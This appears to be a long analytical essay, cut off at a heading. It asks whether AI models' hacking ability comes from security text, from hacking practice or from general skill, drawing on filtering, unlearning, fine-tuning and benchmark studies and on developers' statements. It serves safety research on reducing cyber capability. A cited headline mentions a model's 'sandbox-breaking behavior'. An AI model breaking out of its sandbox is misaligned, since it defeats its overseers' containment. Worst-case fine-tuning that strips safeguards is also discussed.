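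Unlearning has a further weakness as evidence of where an ability came from. Suppose researchers use hacking manuals as the target of an unlearning method, and the model's hacking score falls. The method may have disrupted whatever the model uses to process the manuals, including skills it learned from ordinary code. The fall shows that the suppressed processing mattered for hacking, but not where the model learned it. If the score doesn't fall, the method may have left the model another way to reach the same answers. A model trained on filtered data is better evidence, because the researchers know which text it was never trained on.

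In another test, O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 biology questions from research abstracts and asked each one twice, once without help and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models had not learned the facts, but they did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, so the treatment had damaged more than their knowledge of the subject. No defence held up when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the abstracts.

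O'Brien and colleagues were not very worried about knowledge that a model can look up, because a person with a search engine could look it up too. That view is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about biology, but less reassuring for a hacking agent. An agent that finds a description of a technique can also adapt it to the target, run the attack and correct its mistakes, which is most of the work.

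### Can a filter take out hacking knowledge?

An early proposal for excluding security knowledge from the training data of advanced models would remove entries in public vulnerability databases, accounts of how attackers exploit particular kinds of flaw, descriptions of operating system defences, and material on hacking tools. It listed technical reports on real break-ins and the code of some exposed components, such as the part of Linux that handles network traffic, as more debatable candidates.

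Much of this text has a distinctive vocabulary, so a classifier should find it fairly easily. Few users need it, and those who do could train specialised models. Ordinary programmers can write safe software without knowing how to exploit a flaw or get past an operating system's defences, which work without their involvement. If models need many examples to learn a rare subject, a filter could miss some documents and still prevent a model from learning it.

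One objection to removing all security text is that the model will write insecure code. A narrower filter might avoid this by removing only the material on attack and keeping the descriptions of common mistakes and how to avoid them. However, repairing a flaw and attacking it start from the same knowledge, so this filter would leave most of what a model needs to find flaws. At best, it could weaken the model's ability to exploit them.

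Even that may be optimistic, because bug fixes are not the only harmless text that can teach a model to attack software. A processor manual describes what each instruction does, and operating system documentation explains how programs share memory and who has permission to do what. A browser's source code includes the code that an exploit has to manipulate. Attackers need all of this, but so does anyone who writes or repairs low-level software, so removing it from the training data would make the model a worse programmer.

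Medicine and biology are poor guides to filtering out hacking text. A text that teaches medicine is usually about medicine, so a classifier can judge it by its subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier finds tokens related to the unwanted knowledge, while an ideal filter would find the tokens that improve the unwanted ability. The classifier may therefore miss some influential text. Judging by the results, the two sets of tokens seem to overlap enough for filtering to work in medicine, but they probably overlap much less in software. Rathi and Radford also say that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses.

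When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random, filtering became much less effective, and even a small rise in the error rate weakened it noticeably. They could make up for bad labels by filtering more aggressively and training larger models, but the models then lost more of the ability they were supposed to keep. For a security filter, that would mean losing some skill with ordinary code.

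A model can learn something from small remnants of filtered material. OpenAI kept French documents out of the training data for GPT-2, an early language model, but a few of the English documents contained scraps of French, such as a quoted sentence. Rathi and Radford recall that the model still picked up basic French. Security knowledge is scattered in much the same way, in code comments, forum answers and notes on software updates. Token filtering could remove some of these scraps without discarding the surrounding text. The example makes it likely that a filtered model would still know something about hacking. But GPT-2 learned only basic French, so the example doesn't make it likely that a filtered model could build a working exploit for a modern browser.

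In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering became more effective as models grew. They warn that this trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few given in the prompt. If hacking ability comes from general skill, a model that reasons well enough might not need any examples.

Evidence from current models gives only limited support to this last idea. For example, the agents in ExploitGym used publicly known techniques to escape the browser engine's sandbox. A model that had never read about these techniques might have had to reinvent them, and nobody has shown that it could. So removing text on exploitation could well weaken a model's ability to exploit flaws, at least while it has no internet access and nobody gives it the missing documents. Removing the knowledge needed to find flaws looks much harder.

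### What happened when a developer removed security material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model whose weights it plans to let anyone download. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* in The Indian Express, the company removed cyber-related data from the text and reinforcement-learning environments used in development, but kept general coding skills. Anthropic also tried to reduce the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7.

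Moonshot tested K3.1 Pro on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. It scored 81.0%, and a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. The filtered model failed twice as often, on 19.0% of the test instead of 9.5%, but it kept about nine-tenths of the score, which is the more useful comparison for judging how much of the ability survived. The difference may be larger on harder targets, because the stronger model was already close to 100% on this test.

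The result fits poorly with a strong version of the content account, which predicts a large fall. But it isn't a clean test of that account, for two reasons.

Moonshot removed hacking text and hacking practice together, so the 9.5-point difference could come from losing either one or both. Separating the effects would require training two more models, one with just the text removed and one with just the practice removed. This also makes it hard to use the result as evidence against the view that hacking ability comes from practice.

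The company also seems to have removed the material from a late stage of training. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* says that the text was removed from the mid-training data, the selected material used towards the end of pretraining. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its post-training. If that is right, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in the earlier and much larger part of pretraining. Its 81.0% would then show how well a model can hack without further security material, rather than without any.

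Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro still did better on cyber tasks than its predecessor, K3, despite the filtering. According to Maier, the company had used substantially more computing power for reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. If the filter removed most of the security tasks, practice on other tasks must have made the model better at hacking, as the general-skill account predicts. This conclusion is tentative because some security tasks may have remained, and the model may have learned much the same skills from ordinary debugging tasks.

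All of these figures come from Moonshot, and The Indian Express notes that nobody has verified them independently. The company has promised to publish the filtered model's weights by 4 November. Outsiders will then be able to test that model, but they could repeat the comparison only if Moonshot also released the version without the filter.

A cleaner experiment would train models from scratch, as O'Brien and colleagues did. One model would be trained on everything, a second on everything except material on attack, and a third on everything except an equal amount of randomly chosen technical text. The third would show how much of any drop in ability comes simply from having less technical text. All three would get the same post-training. Researchers would then test them on ordinary programming and, separately, on finding and exploiting flaws that became public only after the training data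 ended. Giving the second model the removed manuals during some tests would show whether it lacked only facts that an agent could look up.

Neither Moonshot nor the three groups that filtered biology, weapons and medical text ran this experiment. The main difficulty is cost, because researchers would have to pretrain several models large enough to hack. A model with 6.9 billion parameters can answer enough quiz questions to show the effect of a filter, but it would probably fail at nearly every serious exploit whether or not its training data included the manuals.

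## Adding security material and measuring what is gained

Researchers can also run the experiment in the opposite direction, by training a finished model further on security material and testing whether it gets better at hacking. This needs far less computation than pretraining a new model, and several groups have done it.

But a before-and-after comparison alone can overstate the effect of security content. Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 hacking tasks, and 32 after training on 500 records of solved hacking tasks. Those records also showed it how to use a command line, recover from an error and submit an answer in the right form. If the original model instead trains on 500 records of ordinary programming and solves 28 tasks, only 4 of the 12 extra tasks are due to the security content. The model trained on programming is the control, and ideally it gets the same amount of training, in the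 same format and from the same teacher.

The result also depends on the kind of material the researchers add. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), which surveys specialised security models, distinguishes security text, sets of examples and reinforcement learning. The content account predicts that text alone will raise hacking ability, while the practice account predicts that the big gains will come from rewarded attempts.

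### Text to read

Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B shows the effect of training on text alone. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*. They started with Llama 3.1-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. They collected over four terabytes of web pages, discarded more than 99% of the data, and trained the model on the remaining 5.1 billion tokens.

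The model improved on two of four knowledge tests. Its score rose from 63.0% to 72.0% on matching descriptions of flaws to standard categories of weakness, and from 62.3% to 66.2% on questions about attackers and their methods. It stayed at 84.8% on the third test and fell from 73.5% to 72.3% on the fourth. The model also lost 2.4 points on a broad test of general knowledge.

Both gains came on tests that draw on public security databases. Kassianik and colleagues wanted pages from the same databases in their training text, and they dropped most of their quality filters after finding that the filters removed some of those pages. That makes sense for a model meant to help security staff. But they don't mention checking for test questions when they describe how they prepared the data, and the gains may mostly reflect better recall of reference material.

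In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, another general model of the same size, on about twice as much text (11.8 billion tokens). The model's average score over nine security tests rose from 80.8% to 84.6%. Two of the tests account for 80% of the rise, and one of them is the weakness-matching test on which Cisco's model improved most.

They also trained versions on parts of the collection, and the choice of text evidently mattered more than the amount. About 11.7 billion tokens of security text filtered from the web raised the average by 1.85 points, while a hand-picked set of 0.15 billion tokens raised it by 3.64.

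The hand-picked collection included hacking tutorials and write-ups of penetration tests, and Suryanto and colleagues generated a quiz from the same documents. The model's score on the quiz questions about offensive skills rose from 88.2% to 88.7% after training on all the text. That is a very small gain, given that the questions came from documents it had just been trained on. Qwen3's earlier training probably covered much of this public material, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model that had never seen any would gain.

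The chat version of RedSage gained more, but the extra gain is hard to attribute to security material. It averaged 81.3% on the security tests, against 75.7% for Qwen3's chat version, and 73.3% on general tests, against 65.9%. Suryanto and colleagues mixed general examples into the last stages of training, and the model seems to have become better at answering test questions on any subject. A control trained on only the general examples would have shown how much of the 5.6-point security gain remained without the security material.

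The measured gain also depends on the choice of tests. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* cites a gain of 15.88 points for Llama-Primus-Base, a model that the security company Trend Micro made by training Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on security text. Suryanto and colleagues tested the same two models and found a difference of 3.2 points in their average scores. Without one of the tests, that difference falls to less than half a point.

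### Quiz scores and attacks

Neither Kassianik and colleagues nor Suryanto and colleagues report how their models did on hands-on hacking tasks, so their results can't show whether training a model on more text about hacking makes it better at breaking into systems.

Quiz scores are probably a poor substitute for practical tests. The chat version of Qwen3-8B answered 86% of RedSage's offensive-skills questions correctly. In a separate study by Amazon researchers, Qwen3-8B solved 43 of 323 capture-the-flag tasks (13%), including only three of the 192 at university level. The larger Qwen3-32B scored less than three points higher on the quiz but solved 71 of the capture-the-flag tasks.

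Quizzes may also miss changes in attack skill. WhiteRabbitNeo-V2-8B is a version of Llama 3.1-8B that its developers tuned for offensive security work. Kassianik and colleagues found that it scored within one point of the original on all four of their tests. The tuning may have mainly removed refusals, or it may have improved hands-on skill that the tests don't measure. To find out which, researchers would have to test both models on hands-on tasks.

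### Worked solutions to imitate

The Amazon researchers ran two experiments that did use hands-on tests. In both, they trained Qwen3 models on step-by-step records of capture-the-flag tasks, keeping only those records that ended with the correct flag.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, first had to get old contest challenges running again. They rebuilt 658 challenges and had two other models attempt them, sometimes with a published write-up as a hint. After removing the hints from the records of these attempts, they had 486 records from 274 challenges.

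*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no working challenges. One copy of a language model acted as the contestant and another as the computer it was trying to break into. The second copy worked out the computer's responses from a published write-up of the challenge, and it could give small hints. The researchers generated 9,464 records this way.

The table shows how many tasks Qwen3-32B solved before and after each kind of training. The counts follow from the published percentages.

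| Contest tasks | Total | Before training | After 486 real records | After 9,464 simulated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school level | 91 | 60 | 76 | 75 |
| University level | 192 | 9 | 20 | 26 |
| Professional level | 40 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 323 | 71 (22.0%) | 103 (31.9%) | 108 (33.4%) |

These gains are large compared with the effect of security text on quiz scores. However, half of the 32 extra tasks in the CTF-Dojo experiment were at high-school level, and the trained model still failed about nine in ten of the university tasks.

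Overlap between the new training data and the tests is unlikely to explain the gains. CTF-Dojo removed three challenges that also appeared in the tests, and Cyber-Zero left out every write-up from the contests used in its tests. Qwen3's original pretraining data could still have included solutions to the test tasks. That would affect its scores both before and after the new training, although the new training might have made it better at using what it remembered.

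The lack of a proper control is a bigger problem. The researchers collected the CTF-Dojo records with the same agent software that they used for testing, and gave the Cyber-Zero records a compatible format. The models therefore learned to operate the test software as well as to hack. The main comparisons are with the untrained models and other companies' models, not with a Qwen3 model trained on the same number of programming records in the same format.

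Zhuo and colleagues included a rough substitute in the Cyber-Zero study by testing models that other researchers had trained to fix software bugs. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7% of the contest tasks, while the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size solved 23.2%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that skill in debugging and writing code does not transfer to security.

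Their own results suggest instead that the bug-fixing models started with low scores because they were too used to one kind of task. They found that the smaller one failed to follow basic instructions and had probably become too specialised. After training on the hacking records, it solved 16.7% of the tasks, almost the same as the general model of its size with the same training (16.8%). The larger pair also ended up close together, at 26.3% and 27.9%. Training on the new records seems to have corrected the over-specialisation. If so, the low starting scores are poor evidence against the general-skill account.

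Related work on repair suggests that models also learn general computer skills from security tasks. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automatically built over 1,000 practice environments from public reports of flaws, then trained Qwen3-32B on records of another model repairing those flaws. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 5.3% to 35.8% at repairing recent flaws, and from 12.5% to 31.3% on Terminal Bench, a set of general command-line tasks. The study didn't test attacks, so it doesn't show how much the same training would help an attacker.

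### Practice with a reward

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains models to gain full control of Linux test machines, points out that a model imitating a teacher sees only the situations the teacher got into, so it has no example to follow when it makes a mistake the teacher never made. Learning by practice should not have this weakness. The paper also argues that imitation can make a model look like its teacher without making it as capable. Its training therefore starts with worked solutions and continues with reinforcement learning, where the main reward is for gaining full control.

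*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) trained a model on cryptography puzzles, using a program that generates new ones from 50 families of algorithms. Given eight attempts at each challenge in a set it had not seen, the model solved 35% before training and 88% after.

The program changes the details each time, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But the new challenges came from the same generator as the practice ones, so they tested the model on new versions of familiar problems more than on unfamiliar kinds of attack. The paper also describes the trained model as using its tools more reliably, which it might also have learned from practice on other tasks. Cryptography puzzles are also only one part of hacking.

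### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, the company tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled and well-funded attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained the larger version further with OpenAI's reinforcement-learning methods, using 264 challenges from hacking contests. They kept a separate set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

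The trained version did slightly better on the professional set, but the difference was within the margin of error. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model. None of the models completed any of five simulated networks without hints from the researchers. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the trained version did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

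Wallace and colleagues took more care than most to avoid overlap. They removed challenges that appeared in more than one of their sets. They also blocked websites with published solutions, and saw no sign that the model had looked up an answer. They did not train a control model on other tasks, but that matters less because there was hardly any gain to explain.

The same approach worked better in biology, largely because the original model had refused many questions and scored higher once it stopped refusing. It never refused in the cyber tests, so its scores there could not improve in the same way. Most of its failures in those tests had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, made mistakes with tools or gave up on a good idea too soon. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice helped so little, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively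 on general agent tasks.

This supports the general-skill account, at least for gpt-oss. If a model fails because it mismanages a long task, more practice on short hacking puzzles may not help. However, 264 challenges is a small set, and Wallace and colleagues say it covered cryptography well but contained no real zero-days. They also used simple tools. The result is good evidence that this training added little, but it is weaker evidence about what more extensive practice could do.

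Qwen3-32B improved a lot after training on 486 worked solutions, but gpt-oss gained no more than four points when Wallace and colleagues had it imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. This may be because gpt-oss already had the general agent habits that Qwen3 still had to learn. The value of added material depends on what a model has already learned, so material that adds little to one model could still matter to a model that had none of it.

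### Larger training runs and better agent software

Later models have improved at security tasks during reinforcement learning. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a single training run that mixed programming, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage for the larger of its two models. Scores on the company's own cyber test rose during training, as did scores in the other areas. On one programming test, the larger model's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

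This makes it unlikely that the small gain for gpt-oss reflects a general limit of reinforcement learning. But it cannot show whether the security tasks caused Xiaomi's gain, because cyber scores would be expected to rise in a run like this under both the practice account and the general-skill account. To find out, Xiaomi would have to repeat the run with the security tasks replaced by an equal amount of programming and compare the cyber scores.

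Researchers have also got much better results from models without training them. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes software that splits an attack into stages, runs several agents in parallel and lets them share what they find. With this software, the freely downloadable GLM-5.2 solved 39 of the 40 professional tasks in Cybench. Qwen3-32B had solved seven of the same tasks after training. GLM-5.3 solved 157 tasks on the harder ExploitGym.

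GLM-5.2 is a newer and stronger model, which may explain much of the difference on Cybench, and it may also have been exposed to published solutions. The software also gives the agents expert security knowledge during the attack. Still, the paper found that every component of the software improved the results. A model can therefore exceed its score after extra training if it has better software, and the limit that Wallace and colleagues found applied to one model with fairly simple tools.

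### Was the ability already there?

A latent ability is one that a model has but does not show until a small change brings it out. Large gains from little training suggest the ability was latent, because a small set of examples cannot contain much new knowledge.

The 486 records in the CTF-Dojo experiment had at most 32,768 tokens each, or at most about 16 million in total. Qwen3-8B-Base had already trained on 36 trillion, more than two million times as much. The new records covered none of the test tasks, yet the models trained on them got better at cryptography, at working out what compiled programs do and at several other kinds of challenge. The models probably already knew a good deal about these subjects, since 486 examples seem too few to teach them all. More likely, they learned from the examples to run a tool, read the output and try something else. The retraining tests on filtered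 models are based on the same idea.

However, the models were probably learning something about hacking as well as how to behave, or at least needed many different examples before they could use what they knew. If the records had only taught behaviour, the first hundred or so should have produced most of the gain. Instead, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose almost in proportion to the number of records, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 19.8% after 100 records, compared with 20.1% before training. The smaller model also gained nothing on the high-school tasks from a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, but improved clearly when it trained on all of them.

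Giving the untrained model more attempts is a more direct test of whether an ability is latent. If it is, the model should succeed occasionally, and with enough attempts it should catch up with the trained model. In the cryptography study, the untrained model solved 35% of challenges in eight attempts and the trained model solved 88%. Assuming for simplicity that all challenges are equally hard and all attempts are independent, the chance of success per attempt is about 5% for the untrained model and 23% for the trained one. The untrained model would then need around 39 attempts to solve 88% of the challenges.

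Real challenges vary in difficulty, and before practice a model might solve some of them often and others never, however many attempts it gets. If practice makes it solve the first kind more reliably, the practice has brought out an ability the model already had. If the model begins to solve challenges it had failed hundreds of times, it has probably learned something new.

Published results do not settle which of these happened. In the Cyber-Zero study, Zhuo and colleagues gave the trained and untrained 14-billion-parameter models up to five attempts, and the trained model stayed ahead throughout. On the university tasks, a second attempt raised the trained model's score from 7.7% to 9.6% and the untrained model's from 2.0% to 3.0%. Five attempts are too few to show whether the untrained model would eventually catch up. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from gpt-oss's scores and estimated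 that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but an attacker on a live system would probably set off alarms long before then.

Qwen3-32B solved 71 contest tasks before it was trained on any of the new records. This latent ability counts against the strongest version of the practice account, in which a model can hardly hack until it has trained on hacking tasks. The case against this account is weaker for long attacks on real networks, because the studies that found large gains tested contest puzzles.

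But latent ability fits the content account and the general-skill account equally well. Qwen3 could have acquired it from contest write-ups in its pretraining data or from ordinary code, and the extra training would have brought it out either way. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to train a model on the same few hundred worked solutions after pretraining it without any hacking text. If that model improved as much as Qwen3-32B did, the ability the solutions brought out could not have depended on hacking text in pretraining.

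## Comparing released models trained with and without hacking tasks

Outside researchers can add a few hundred hacking tasks to the training of a small model, but they cannot afford to train two versions of a leading one. The companies that build leading models can, and some have said whether they trained a particular model on hacking tasks. Comparing those models' scores is the closest thing to a full-scale test of whether hacking ability comes from practice. The test is rough because the models also differ in other ways, and outsiders have to rely on the companies' descriptions of how they trained them.

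### What the developers say

Anthropic has said the most about how training shaped its released models' hacking abilities. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) reports that the company experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them more than its other abilities. A developer could attempt this by removing harmful text from the training data, withholding practice on hacking tasks, or suppressing the skill afterwards. Each method would test a different explanation of where hacking ability comes from, so Opus 4.7's scores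 are hard to interpret without knowing which one Anthropic chose.

Anthropic's statements about its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, are more useful. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the July 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training the model on cyber tasks and did the same with Opus 4.8. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill the model shows "likely" comes from general improvements. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim about Claude Sonnet 5, which it describes as not optimised for cyber capabilities.

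OpenAI, by contrast, says that it directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. It has not released an otherwise identical model without that training, so outside researchers can't compare the two.

It is less clear how Anthropic trained its strongest hacking models. Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview in June 2026. The cyber chapter of the Opus 5 card compares Mythos 5 with Opus 5 on many tests but never describes Mythos 5's training, although a reader could easily infer from Anthropic's contrast between the two models that Mythos 5 did practise hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 introduces its cyber results without mentioning training on cyber tasks.

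The newest models don't help much with this comparison. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so comparing them can't show the effect of training on hacking tasks. Mowshowitz's review of the new system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), titles its section on training "The Usual Model Training Summary", which suggests that the card's account is routine. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* carries a headline about GPT-6 Cyber, a new OpenAI model that can find and exploit flaws. That model may have had special training, as its name suggests, or it may be a general model with looser restrictions, like Mythos.

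### The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the Firefox test where Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two. In 29 more attempts it gained register control, meaning it could set a value in one of the processor's small storage locations, which is a big step towards a working exploit but still short of one.

The two models differed less in causing crashes than in producing exploits. On Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two least severe tiers. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 275, depending on whether Anthropic's counts for the two tiers overlap. Mythos Preview therefore caused two to four times as many of these crashes, but produced about 90 times as many Firefox exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the whole change to general improvements.

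A rival explanation is that Mythos Preview was the first Claude model to go through a lot of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. Hacking suits this method because success is easy to check automatically and there is a huge amount of public software to practise on. Anthropic had already built environments in which its models practise programming, and it could have turned the hacking tests from its safety work into practice tasks. The model's existing programming skill would also have helped, because reinforcement learning only works if some early attempts succeed.

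Mythos Preview's gains also seem consistent with training aimed at hacking. It improved most at hacking, quite a lot at programming and less in most other areas. Training a larger model on more text usually brings broad, moderate gains, whereas a sharp rise in one skill often means that the developer trained for it. For example, competition mathematics and competitive programming both improved quickly once developers targeted them.

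This explanation is speculation based only on public scores. It contradicts Anthropic's statement, unless "explicitly" allows for some security tasks among the programming tasks. If it is right, practice environments matter more than size, and other developers could match Mythos Preview's hacking ability with a smaller model.

A sharp rise in exploits can also come from a modest general improvement. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete 0.6% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 60%. The second model produces about a hundred times as many exploits, although it is only about one and a half times as reliable at each step. Crashes need fewer steps, so they should rise more slowly, as they did for Mythos Preview.

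The British institute AISI interprets the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a by-product of general progress, much as Anthropic does for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics consider the two models on par on a range of cyber benchmarks. If general progress produces hacking skill, two leading companies should reach similar levels at about the same time. But they could also have started giving their models hacking practice at about the same time, and OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find flaws. The similarity is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

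### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

Opus 5 allows a better comparison because Anthropic has said clearly that it left cyber tasks out of the model's training, and has published the model's scores beside those of Mythos 5. The table gives the results from the Opus 5 system card. The last column shows Opus 5's result divided by Mythos 5's.

| Test and result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
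|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: any memory crash, share of targets | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete control, number of targets | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: at least register control, share of 250 attempts | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 97% |
| Firefox: working exploit, out of 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| ExploitBench: average capabilities shown, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 94% |
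| ExploitBench: runs code of its own choice, out of 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: average share of challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |

On the first three tests, Opus 5 does nearly as well as Mythos 5 at the early stages of an attack and clearly worse at the last stage. Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is almost as good at finding vulnerabilities but not as good at developing exploits. That describes the OSS-Fuzz results fairly, since the model has to find each flaw itself in that test.

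It describes the Firefox results less accurately. In that test, Anthropic gives the model crashes that Opus 4.6 has already found, sorted into 50 categories. The model has to work out which are useful and build an exploit from one. Register control is therefore partial success at exploitation, and a model can't earn it just by finding a flaw. Opus 5 begins to exploit a flaw about as often as Mythos 5 but finishes less often. Opus 5 turned 60% of its partial successes into working exploits, compared with 98% for Mythos 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

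ExploitBench also starts from a known flaw. Opus 5 showed 94% as many of the benchmark's capabilities as Mythos 5 on average, but it reached the final one in only 75% as many runs. Together, the three tests suggest that Opus 5 can do much of the earlier exploitation work and is weak mainly at finishing an exploit.

Opus 5 could be only slightly less reliable than Mythos 5 at each step and still produce far fewer complete exploits, so the percentages in the last column do not measure how much skill Opus 5 has. In the ten-step example, a model that gets each step right about 95% of the time finishes about 60% of its exploits, while one that gets each step right about 99.8% of the time finishes about 98%.

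Chance may explain part of the OSS-Fuzz gap. If the two models were equally likely to produce each of the 17 cases of complete control, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in twenty. Judging by the number of attempts alone, the Firefox gap is much larger than chance would explain. However, Anthropic gives the model five attempts in each category and lets it choose among the crashes, so the 131 exploits are not 131 different flaws, and one useful flaw could account for many of them.

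The near tie at finding flaws may also be due to the OSS-Fuzz test having become too easy to separate the models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took complete control of 17 targets, yet it caused a crash on 78.7% of them overall, slightly less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5. All three models score close to 80% at finding flaws despite differing widely at exploitation, and most of the remaining targets may be out of reach for all of them.

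Newer results support this suspicion. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's discovery results on Mozilla's code. On a new Anthropic test with 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%. Opus 5.5's score was 91% of Mythos 5.2's, but it missed 1.8 times as many flaws. So these later models, at least, could still differ greatly in finding flaws. Because the flaws in Anthropic's test had already been published, the models may have remembered some of them.

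We can't use the newer pair to test the practice account without knowing whether either model practised hacking.

### Attacks on whole networks

If hacking ability comes from practice, a model without hacking practice should do especially badly on attacks with many steps. AISI tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated networks, and the results, which Anthropic published in the model's system card, don't fit that prediction.

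Opus 5 completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in eight of ten attempts. AISI judged this comparable to the results of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since a model with a true success rate between about 45% and 97% could plausibly succeed eight times.

"Doing Life" is a newer network of a similar kind with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on its best attempt, one step further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average. Opus 5 also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", the simulated industrial system. On average, it got further there than Mythos 5 but not as far as Mythos Preview, the only model to have completed that system.

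AISI concluded that the three models are similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they have access. One reason may be that AISI builds its networks around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Exploiting these weaknesses takes patience and a good knowledge of ordinary computer systems, which a model can learn from general agent tasks. It probably requires less of the difficult exploit work at which Opus 5 trails Mythos 5.

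CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular built from analyses of real incidents, gives a different result. It includes simulated employees and monitoring systems that respond to the attacker. On the nine challenges Anthropic used, Opus 5 solved 33.7% on average and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%. Because Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, the gap is unlikely to come from remembered solutions. The test therefore gives some support to the practice account's prediction about long attacks, while AISI's tests give very little.

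### What changed between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5

Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of how much general skill contributes to hacking than its gap to Mythos 5, which has attracted attention. Anthropic says it trained neither Opus model on cyber tasks. If general skill contributes little to hacking without practice, Opus 5 should be only modestly better at it than Opus 4.8.

Instead, its scores rose sharply. The share of OSS-Fuzz targets it crashed about doubled, and its Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131. On ExploitBench, it executed code of its own choice in 99 runs, up from 2. Anthropic reports that the model improved broadly over the same period, most of all at programming, using a computer and long office tasks.

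This looks much like the earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, when crashes increased severalfold and exploits increased far more. The argument that Mythos Preview was secretly trained on hacking tasks rested partly on the idea that such a jump is hard to get without targeted training. If Anthropic's statements about the Opus models are true, that idea is wrong, or at least much less plausible than it seemed in April.

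Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench challenges. Three models that Anthropic says it did not optimise for hacking therefore range from 0 to 99 complete exploits on ExploitBench. That range is much wider than the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, so something other than targeted hacking practice must have a large effect.

General skill is the most likely explanation, but it may not be the only one. A newer model may also have been trained on more text about hacking. Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, and by then Anthropic and others had published a good deal about AI-built exploits. Most of the known flaws in these tests were also public before that date.

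### How much of the gap is due to practice?

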